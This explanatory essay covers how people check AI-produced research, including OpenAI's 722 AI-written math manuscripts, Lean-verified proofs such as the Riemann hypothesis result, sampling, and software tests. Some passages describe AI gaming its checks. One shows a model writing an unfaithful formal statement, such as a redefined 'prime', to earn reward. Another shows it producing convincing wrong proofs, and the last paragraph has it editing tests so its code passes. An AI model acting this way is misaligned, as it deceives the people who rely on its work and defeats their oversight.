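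If one check finds nothing, the chance that the claim is wrong falls from 2% to about 0.8%. A second, independent check is then worth $10 only if the error would cost more than about $2,100, and a third only if it would cost more than about $5,100. If the second checker would miss the same errors as the first, her check is not worth paying for, however much the error would cost.

Under this rule, some claims deserve much more checking than others. An error in the date of a company's founding may cost the reader nothing, so the date isn't worth checking. If a wrong drug dose could cause $1 million worth of harm, a $10 check prevents an expected loss of $600 even if the chance of error is only one in a thousand. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. Graders rated roughly 3% of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's as catastrophic,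 meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

A reader could start by checking the claims that directly answer her question. In the Japanese set, these made up 460 of the 1,738 claims used to test the models, or 26%. At that proportion, a 300-claim report would have about 80 such claims, and checking them would take 13 hours instead of 50 for all 300. But she might skip a claim that looks like background even though the conclusion depends on it, such as the town's current population in the reservoir report.

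A reader should not use an answer, or start checking it, if the checks worth making would take more effort than doing the work from scratch or more than the answer is worth.

Organisations often check less than they should under this rule, partly because the person who does a check is rarely the one who benefits. A referee spends an evening reading a paper carefully, but the loss from a missed error falls on people who later rely on the paper, so her own *L* may be close to zero. In a small survey described in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said that they do not thoroughly check references. Reviewers cannot rely on authors to have done so, since 39 of 94 authors said that they copy citation entries without checking.

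Targets can have the same effect. The company that He and colleagues studied counted merged pull requests, so reviewers helped it reach its target by approving changes without comment and slowed it down if they spent an hour finding a fault. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside output targets.

If a fault in a program is easy to notice and takes five minutes to undo, *L* is small and it may be cheaper to repair faults as they appear than to check for them in advance. But an organisation needs a good estimate of its error rate to know whether it can check less, and that estimate comes largely from its own checks. If 2% of claims are wrong, careful reviewers who find 60% of the errors will report errors in 1.2% of claims, while hurried reviewers who find 15% will report errors in 0.3%. A manager who takes 0.3%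 as the true rate will think a careful $10 check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $5,600, when the correct threshold is about $830, and will order fewer checks.

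## What happened when AI systems produced more research than experts could review?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics at once. An unreleased AI model had produced most of the work. Mathematicians could not slow the output until reviewers caught up, as a company can when it falls behind on checking.

### The October release

OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems as an internal test. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing power per result as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI then published the results it judged significant enough. It sorted the manuscripts into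 372 families, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

In August, OpenAI had published a much smaller set of mathematical results from one of its models. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page document with ten results, each with a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. In October, OpenAI had formal proofs for about 300 of the main results, or 42%, which is consistent with counting one main result for each of the 722 manuscripts. Between August and October, the number of results with a formal proof rose from 10 to about 300, while the number without one rose from zero to about 420.

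OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a formal proof might be faulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. Reports differ on who found the error behind the withdrawals. Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Both could be true, for example if an outside reader pointed out the error and the audit then traced how far it had spread. Either way, the error got through whatever checks OpenAI ran before publication.

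### One sign error in three manuscripts

Retraction Watch explains in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts concerned "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional geometric objects. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that all three came from a group of manuscripts without formal proofs.

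A wrong sign is easy to overlook and can ruin a proof. For example, an argument may depend on two equal terms cancelling, so that *a* − *a* = 0. If the minus should have been a plus, the total is 2*a*, and everything derived from the zero loses its support. A later paper may cite only the finished construction without repeating the calculation, so its referee won't see the error.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to three manuscripts and that he suspects readers will find more errors. The families average just under two manuscripts each, so many manuscripts probably share a family with at least one other. An error in a main result also affects any manuscript that derives consequences from it. If the first proof fails, an alternative proof that doesn't rely on it may still establish the theorem.

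Dependence can also make checking more efficient. A reader who had noticed the wrong sign in time could have stopped all three manuscripts. Reviewers with limited time would therefore do well to start with the manuscripts that others build on most, but they first need to know which those are. Fakti reports that OpenAI intends to describe the dependencies between proofs better in future releases.

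In the 14 revised manuscripts, OpenAI repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and replaced an obsolete citation. Repairing a proof can leave the theorem unchanged, but correcting a theorem's statement means the manuscript originally claimed something it had not proved. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that OpenAI amended several manuscripts because mistakes had invalidated their results.

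### Who could read the manuscripts?

Readers had trouble deciding where to start. The abstracts alone filled about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called the list overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *De la pure folie* (2026) reports that some academics needed nearly an hour to read the table of contents and abstracts.

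The manuscripts were often hard to follow. A senior colleague of Lee's found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved, but could not understand the paper. He told her he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that other researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas, as well as results that somebody else had already proved. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the manuscripts he looked at did better at citing other authors, but *De la pure folie* mentions very short bibliographies.

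Tao worried that AI systems can present wrong mathematics well. Some of the badly presented mathematics in these manuscripts may also be right. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, counted "dozens" of remarkable results in the release, including advances on the Riemann hypothesis. An editor who rejected every unreadable manuscript would save a lot of time but might discard a major theorem.

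If a specialist needed one 40-hour week to read each of the about 420 manuscripts without a formal proof closely, reading them all would take 16,800 hours, or more than eight working years for one person. The figure of one week per manuscript is invented and could be far too low, since Lee points out that some long technical papers take years to review.

Very few people are qualified to read any particular manuscript, so the eight working years can't be spread across the whole profession. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his speciality, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Researchers in other branches of mathematics can't review the rest for him.

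OpenAI spent a few hours of computing on a typical result, but the people who have to read the results are mathematicians who have their own research to do and did not choose the problems. Lee asks who should do this work. The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes the release, called it a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Townsend's proposal was more modest: OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had formal proofs. Mathematicians could then have begun with about 300 results whose logic a computer had already checked, although they would still have had to confirm that each formal statement matched the result in the paper.

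### How many of the manuscripts are wrong?

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the manuscripts without a formal proof. His view fits Townsend's suspicion that there are more errors to find. If 95% of the 420 manuscripts without formal proofs are sound, 21 are unsound, and nobody yet knows which.

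The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised on the first day make up 2.4% of the release. That figure is a minimum, because it includes only problems that somebody found. To estimate the true number, we would need to know how many manuscripts people had checked and how good they were at finding errors. If checkers catch 60% of the flawed manuscripts they read, then 17 corrections imply:

- about 28 flawed manuscripts, if they had read all 722
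- about 57, if they had read half
- about 283, if they had read a tenth

Even these estimates depend on the checked manuscripts being typical. An auditor may well start with the ones that look doubtful, which would make the release seem worse than it is. Some of the revisions were also minor. But a short list of corrections is reassuring only if readers also record which manuscripts they checked and found sound.

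Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. He presents this as a matter of open science, but it would also help readers judge the results that OpenAI did publish. Suppose the model can solve 300 of 4,000 problems. If it writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700, 74 of its 374 proofs will be wrong, or about a fifth. If it does so for only 0.2%, about 7 of 307 will be wrong, or about 2%. The number of correct proofs is the same, so readers can't distinguish the two cases without knowing how the model behaves when it fails.

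The prompt may have made convincing failures more likely. thezvi quotes a line telling the model that, even if a problem is open, "you should resolve it and present a full solution". A model that follows this instruction too literally will write something that looks like a solution when it doesn't have one. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted, but that number doesn't show how many failures looked like successes.

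Lee asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own public models. Its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite as a proof without a complete expert audit. This verdict also needs checking, because a model can mistakenly reject a correct proof.

### Smaller batches that experts graded

Experts can measure an error rate if they grade every answer in a batch. They came close to this with First Proof, a set of ten research problems that 11 mathematicians published on 5 February 2026 and gave AI systems about a week to solve. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* calls it perhaps the most robust test of its kind at the time.

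OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten math problems. After expert feedback, it said at least five were likely correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Experts judged another attempt incorrect, although OpenAI had been confident in it, and several others were still under review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that publicly available models solved only two of the ten.

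The conditions for checking were unusually good, because there were only ten problems and the leading experts who set them had already solved them. OpenAI still wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The wrong attempt also shows that OpenAI's confidence was not a reliable guide to correctness, which matters for October's release because OpenAI chose what to publish.

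We can't infer from the score what share of the October manuscripts are correct. In a sample of ten, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 19% to 81%. OpenAI's staff also helped the model by having experts review its output and by asking it to expand some answers, though they did not suggest strategies for the proofs. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called the work a "chaotic sprint" and said the method left a lot to be desired. The model was at least seven months older than the one that produced the October manuscripts, and the October problems were different.

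In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. These reviewers had already investigated the same questions, so they were well placed to notice what was wrong or missing, but they may also have preferred their own approach. Two rejections are weak evidence of the general quality of such studies, because even if half of them deserved to be accepted, two in a row would fail a quarter of the time.

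Either exercise would be hard to repeat with hundreds of manuscripts. First Proof worked because the experts had found the answers before the models tried, and Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had already done the research. For most of the October problems, no human solution existed to compare with the model's.

### Publishing everything or holding it back

Mathematicians had been asking AI companies for more openness before the October release. In September, after OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about fluid flow, more than 8,000 people signed a statement criticising the company for rushing out the result without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The dispute led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians. On 29 September, the group published recommendations asking companies to be more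 open when they announce results, including about which model they used.

OpenAI consulted the group before the October release and followed some of its advice. It published the manuscripts with estimates of the computing power used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. It keeps a public log of corrections and leaves earlier versions online. But it did not name the model or release the full prompts, which the group had recommended, as Tom's Hardware notes. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the results.

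Even with this information, someone would have to read the proofs. Readers can check the prompt for hints and use the model's name to look up its record on other problems, but neither shows whether there is a sign error on page 30.

The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI in their field, had raised this problem in the spring. Currier (2026) quotes a New York Times article of 2 June on the declaration, which lists accuracy and reliability among the things that AI may threaten. Journal editors were already complaining about large numbers of plausible AI-generated papers with errors that mathematicians found hard to see. These complaints support the idea that such errors are hard to detect, but they don't measure how hard, and editors can only complain about papers whose errors somebody found.

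OpenAI then announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company kept the 1,147-page manuscript private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

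This spares other readers from spending months on a manuscript that may be wrong. But OpenAI had already announced the result, so for about a month nobody outside the committee could point to a fault in the proof. After criticism, the committee released the manuscript with assessments of its parts. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, argues that the secrecy protected misleading claims. It says that the assessments of the main part mostly checked whether the formal proof matched the claims in ordinary language, and it calls the assessments of two further parts "highly incomplete".

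## Can a computer-checked proof replace a human reader?

According to the Columbia blog, the people who assessed the main part of the Yang–Mills manuscript mostly compared a formal proof with claims in ordinary language. They could leave the logical steps to a computer, which checks the last page as thoroughly as the first. If dividing the work this way is safe, a proof's length matters much less to the person deciding whether to believe it.

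### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which checked the formal proofs of OpenAI's ten results in August, is one of a class of programs called proof assistants. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, released it as open-source code in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
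  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number *n* there is a number *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*. The second line is the proof, which uses *n* as the value of *k* and then calls a routine named omega to show that *n* + *n* = 2*n*.

Omega is a tactic, a program that fills in the small steps of a proof. Tactics can be complicated and may contain bugs, but a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. Lean sends the finished steps to a much smaller program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if a fixed set of rules allows it. The kernel checks steps written by an AI model in the same way. If a proof contained a wrong sign like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts in October, the kernel would reject the first step that depended on it.

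Every proof also depends on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is known not to be empty. Users can also add axioms, including the theorem they hope to prove. However, a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, however deep in the proof it appears. The list also shows if an author has skipped a step by writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

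### How a worthless theorem can pass

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes its statement, but not whether the statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model tries to prove it in Lean and defines a prime as a number that is divisible by 1 and by itself. The definition leaves out the word "only", so every number counts as prime, because every number is divisible by 1 and by itself.

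The proof is then trivial, because any even number *n* is the sum of 1 and *n* − 1, which are both "prime" under this definition. For example, 10 is 1 + 9. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the theorem is true under the model's definition. Somebody who reads the theorem without checking that definition will think Lean has confirmed Goldbach's conjecture.

Other errors are less obvious. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula can look familiar but mean something else. A theorem may also assume something impossible, such as a number that is greater than 5 and less than 3, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption.

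In all these cases, the question is whether the formal statement means the same as the claim people care about, which is called statement faithfulness. Sometimes the author discloses the difference. In *ERURH*, Duran (2025) presents Lean code whose conclusion is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Duran notes that the code proves only that the hypothesis follows from certain assumptions, and that other people still need to verify the arguments for those assumptions.

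### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians turned to proof assistants partly because human referees had failed to settle an important case. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement packs equal spheres more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 300 pages of argument and a large body of computer code and calculations.

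The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. They had found no fatal error, but they had run out of energy to continue checking. The journal published the proof in 2005, when most people believed the theorem although nobody had fully checked the proof.

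Hales responded by starting a project called Flyspeck to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. He guessed it would take 20 years of work. His team finished in August 2014, about 11 years after he started, and he and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. During the project, they reorganised the argument and published a list of corrections to the original.

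The mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a machine check for a different reason. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* says that he approached the people working on formal proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to make sure his argument was right. They confirmed it half a year later. In both cases, though, a proof already existed in ordinary mathematical language, and several people spent months or years translating it.

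### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it extends in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are spread among the whole numbers.

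Alpöge published a four-page note and a library of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person checking one line every ten seconds would need about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years, to get through it. Alpöge also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he admitted on 23 November that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

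The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November, the day after its release. Mathlib is a shared library of formal mathematics and the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code. In a joint statement backed by the non-profit that develops Lean, the communities expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct (Mint, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had wanted OpenAI to publish its model's failures, kept a public log of the checks. The table draws on accounts of the log in HeadTopics, Enter.co and unwire.hk.

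| Check | Result by 22 November | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | All 175,187 compiled without errors | Steps that Lean rejects |
| Rebuild the project on a machine with no network | Same proof file, byte for byte (over 61.5 billion bytes) | A proof file that doesn't come from the published code |
| Run the checker nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s | A bug in Lean's own kernel |
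| Run the checker con-leche | Accepted in 3 min 15 s | A bug in Lean's own kernel |
| Run the checker lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 files | A bug in Lean's own kernel |
| List the axioms | The five main theorems use only the three standard ones | A hidden assumption |
| Compare the statement with Mathlib's | Two separate tools found a match | Proof of a different theorem |

Five files initially reached lean4lean's step limit but passed after Sutherland raised it. Two checks were still running on 22 November. Lean's official kernel had accepted each file separately but had not finished checking the complete exported proof, and *Гипотеза Римана*, a Russian news report, also lists an end-to-end check as unfinished.

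Lean is a programming language as well as a checker, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a Lean project can spoil the verification or destroy files. The checkers therefore worked from an exported proof, a file that contains the definitions and proof steps but can't run anything.

Several people have since repeated the checks, including Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one of about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one a day later. Both prove the same results as the original, including a generalised form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. The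 new versions also show that the number of lines is a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics is, since over 99% of the original code turned out to be unnecessary.

### What a person still has to check

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. This fairly describes the risk of an error in the proof's steps, but it leaves out the statement and the axioms, which a person has to judge.

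The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state. In Mathlib's version, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exception for 1 is harmless, though it looks odd. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there and the statement excludes that point.

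A reader also has to know that "zeta function" in Mathlib means the usual one, and the definition there is more technical than the sum in textbooks. Instead of working through it, she can look at two theorems about the function that are proved in Mathlib. The first is that the function equals the textbook sum wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the second is that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. Specialists know these theorems well and can use them to catch an error in the definition, much as a physicist can catch an upside-down formula by checking its units. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland ran a similar check on the whole result by testing whether the proof could also yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

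The part a person has to check can therefore be much shorter than the proof. The kernel has to check the vast number of intermediate results in Alpöge's library, but a person needs to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses. If an intermediate definition is silly, it will either be useless for proving the final statement or do no harm.

The checkers need some human judgment as well. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so the versions are unlikely to share a bug. They all use the same logical rules, though, so they can't protect against a mistake in the rules. According to the joint statement, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect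 proof. Someone still has to make sure that those formal proofs establish the right property, but doing this once covers every later theorem too.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement. The statement was public before anybody had a proof, and the people who wrote it had no reason to make it easy to prove. Less famous results often involve objects that Mathlib doesn't define. In those cases, whoever writes the proof usually writes the definitions too, and increasingly that is an AI model.

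A model that writes its own statement can succeed by making the problem easier. If its developers reward it for every proof the kernel accepts, the false proof of Goldbach's conjecture gets the same reward as a real one. Asking the same model whether its statement is faithful isn't enough, because if it misinterpreted the claim the first time, it may do so again. It is safer for a person to write or approve the statement before the model starts, and then use a comparison tool, as the Lean community did, to confirm that the finished proof proves exactly that statement.

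OpenAI's October release had formal proofs for about 300 of its main results. A specialist who needed an hour to compare each formal statement with its manuscript would spend 300 hours, compared with 12,000 if she spent a 40-hour week reading each proof. The hour is a guess, and it could be far too short for a result with dozens of new definitions. If she missed an error, others would be less likely to notice it later, because the label "formally verified" would discourage them from looking.

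A related problem has already come up in software. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Somebody later found a bug in it. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. A user who knows only that the company verified its product in Lean can't tell which parts those are.

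### What formalisation costs

Checking a formal proof is quick, as the 3 minutes and 15 seconds for the Riemann hypothesis shows, but writing one has taken far longer. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, told Spektrum that formalising one page of a textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when the library already contains all the necessary concepts. At a week per page, a 30-page paper would take one person more than half a year.

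Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, is more optimistic. He presents case studies to support the idea that it is often practical for authors to include checked proofs with their papers. How practical it is depends largely on the subject. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, this factor is probably very large in that field, which would explain why so few of its theorems have been formalized in Lean.

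AI models have greatly reduced the time it takes to formalise a proof, at least for the best-funded projects. Rubinstein's account of the ideas behind Alpöge's proof is 265 pages long and still incomplete. At van Doorn's rate of a week or so per page, a person would need about five years to formalise a text of that length, and probably much longer for research-level material with many new concepts. Alpöge began serious work on 6 October, reached the generalised hypothesis on 16 November and released the finished Lean code four days later.

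The financial cost is harder to estimate. Enter.co mentions a reported $15 million, and 10,000 AI systems working in parallel, for OpenAI's September work on another of the most famous problems in mathematics. Even if that figure is right, it covers the search for a solution as well as any formalisation, and it comes from a different company working on a different problem. Few researchers could spend even a fraction of that on a routine lemma, but most lemmas need far less, and the price of running a model of a given ability has tended to fall.

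Many announced proofs still lack a formal check. In *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, Levi cites a count by the website MLQ.ai, which found that the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 announced AI proofs by 30 November. Anthropic had announced a solution to a 47-year-old computer science problem a week earlier, but acknowledged that no mathematician had checked it.

Formal proofs can also be partial. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider class of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check the next day found that the code compiled and used exactly three additional axioms, which the company had disclosed. These axioms stand in for published theorems that nobody has yet formalised for the project. A specialist still has to confirm that each axiom matches the theorem it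 cites, which is much less work than formalising the theorems. If she overlooks a missing condition, the kernel will not detect the error.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Mathematicians usually read a proof to learn why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a kernel's approval. According to Enter.co, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. That includes Alpöge, who says that some of the mathematics is outside his expertise. James Maynard of Oxford was excited by the result but called its origin in AI "slightly unsatisfying", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

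Understanding why a proof works also lets a reader tell which related problems the method might solve and which assumptions it could do without. Rubinstein has made a start by setting out the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz describes one of its central ideas as building mathematical objects that must be divisible by very high powers but cannot be very large, and exploiting that conflict.

But translating the proof into ordinary language brings back the problem that Lean solved. Two other explanations have appeared, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI models did much of the work on both, and no independent reader has reviewed either in full. A mistake in either could give a mathematician a false idea of why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and she might build on that idea in her own work, even though the hypothesis itself would still be true.

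The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, because "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". He called the announcement historic and expects it will take time to understand the proof.

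### Subjects where the premises come from the world

Most deep research reports are about things that can't be proved from axioms. In the report that recommended a reservoir, Lean could confirm the arithmetic, such as the calculation that the water would last 120 days, but not that people use 200 litres a day or that the longest drought lasted 100 days. Those figures have to come from measuring water use and reading the weather records, and whoever writes the formal version has to enter them as assumptions.

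Formalising the report might still expose the conflict between its two population figures, because the author would have to state how many people the conclusion is about. But it might also hide the conflict. If she entered both figures as assumptions about the same population, they would contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean would then accept a proof that the reservoir is large enough and another that it isn't. It would give no warning unless somebody checked whether the assumptions were consistent.

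In medicine, a program can check that 5 milligrams per kilogram is 350 milligrams for a 70-kilogram patient. Judging whether that dose is safe requires evidence from clinical trials, and the patient has to be similar to the people in those trials. Historians and policy analysts often disagree about what words such as "cause" or "fair" should mean in a particular case. Evans had the same problem with "adoption" in his table of smartphones, and he would have had to choose a meaning before a proof assistant could start.

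## Can sampling, tests or other AI models do the checking?

A proof assistant is little help with an answer whose premises come from water records or market surveys. A reader who doesn't have time to check every premise can instead check a few claims picked at random, test the result without reading the steps, or have another AI model do the checking.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a specialist checks 30 randomly chosen claims from a report and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 30 correct ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰. For *p* = 10%, that chance is about 4%, so the true error rate is probably lower than 10%.

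If *k* random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*k* at 95% confidence, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ᵏ = 5% for *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 checks the limit is 10%, which still allows up to 30 errors in a report of 300 claims.

The rule assumes that the checker never misses an error. If she finds only 60% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.6 × 30), or about 17%. At ten minutes per claim, she has spent five hours instead of 50 hours, but the answer could still contain 50 errors.

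Checking a small sample is more useful for catching bad reports than for confirming that a report is good. The same checker has an 84% chance of finding at least one error in her sample of 30 claims if 10% of the report's claims are wrong, but only a 30% chance if 2% are wrong.

To bring the limit down to 1%, a perfect checker must check 300 claims without finding an error, and a checker who finds 60% of errors must check 500. Sampling therefore saves no time on a single report. But an organisation that receives 1,000 reports from the same system can check 500 claims drawn from all of them in about 83 hours, while checking every report in full would take 50,000 hours. The organisation then has a limit on the system's error rate, at least until the developer changes the model, but it still doesn't know which reports contain the errors.

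Sampling fails when a single false claim is enough to invalidate the conclusion. If one of 300 claims is false, a random sample of 30 has a 10% chance of including it, and a checker who notices 60% of the errors she reads has only a 6% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance that the sample includes it, she would have to check 285 claims. Sampling is even less likely to catch a contradiction between two claims that each look fine alone, because both have to be in the sample, which happens about 1% of the time.

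She can improve her odds by checking the claims that matter more. Huang and colleagues did this for *DeepFact*, grading each claim from 1 to 5 by how much the report's thesis depended on it. Their example quotas assign 40% of the checks to claims central to the argument, 35% to their direct support and none to irrelevant remarks. If a conclusion depends on 60 of the 300 claims and the false step is among them, checking 30 of those 60 at random gives her a 50% chance of including it.

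But the sample is then no longer random, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the report as a whole. Somebody also has to pick the right 60 claims.

### Testing the result

Some answers make predictions that a reader can test without following the steps. The faulty formula √(*h*/*g*), which passed both of the physicist's quick checks, predicts that a stone dropped from 20 metres will land after 1.4 seconds. A real stone takes about two seconds, so anyone with a stopwatch could reject the formula.

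A few numerical checks can prove a result. Suppose a model claims that the first *n* square numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6. If the reader knows that the sum must be a cubic polynomial in *n*, she can confirm the formula by trying four values, because two different cubics agree at three points at most. Without that kind of knowledge, she can't rely on a few checks, because a claim can pass many tests and still be false. The expression *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

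Scientists can check a result by having a second team repeat the experiment instead of reading through the first team's notebooks. If the results differ, something is wrong with one of the experiments. Replication can take as long as the original work, and if both teams use the same faulty instrument, they may get the same wrong result.

Programmers rely most heavily on tests. A test suite is a collection of inputs with the results the program should give, and a computer can run it after every change. In July 2026, a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. At 200 lines an hour, the top speed for careful review in Kemerer and Paulk's study, one person would need about 2,700 hours to read it. Finishing in the same 11 days would take about 30 people reading eight hours a day.

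A rewritten program is unusually well suited to testing, because programmers can give the old and new versions the same input and check that the new output matches the old. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against, so somebody has to decide what it should do before anyone can write a test.

Even a large test suite leaves a lot untested, because a program with 30 on/off settings has over a billion possible configurations. By the rule of three, a program that passes 3,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs probably fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. That may be good enough for ordinary users, but an attacker will look for the inputs that make the program fail.

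Tests that compare outputs don't show whether the program is slow, leaks passwords or is impossible to maintain. If a test's expected output comes from an old bug, the new version has to reproduce the bug to pass. Tests can also reject correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified did. Letting an AI model edit the tests for code it writes adds another risk, because changing a test may be the easiest way to pass it.

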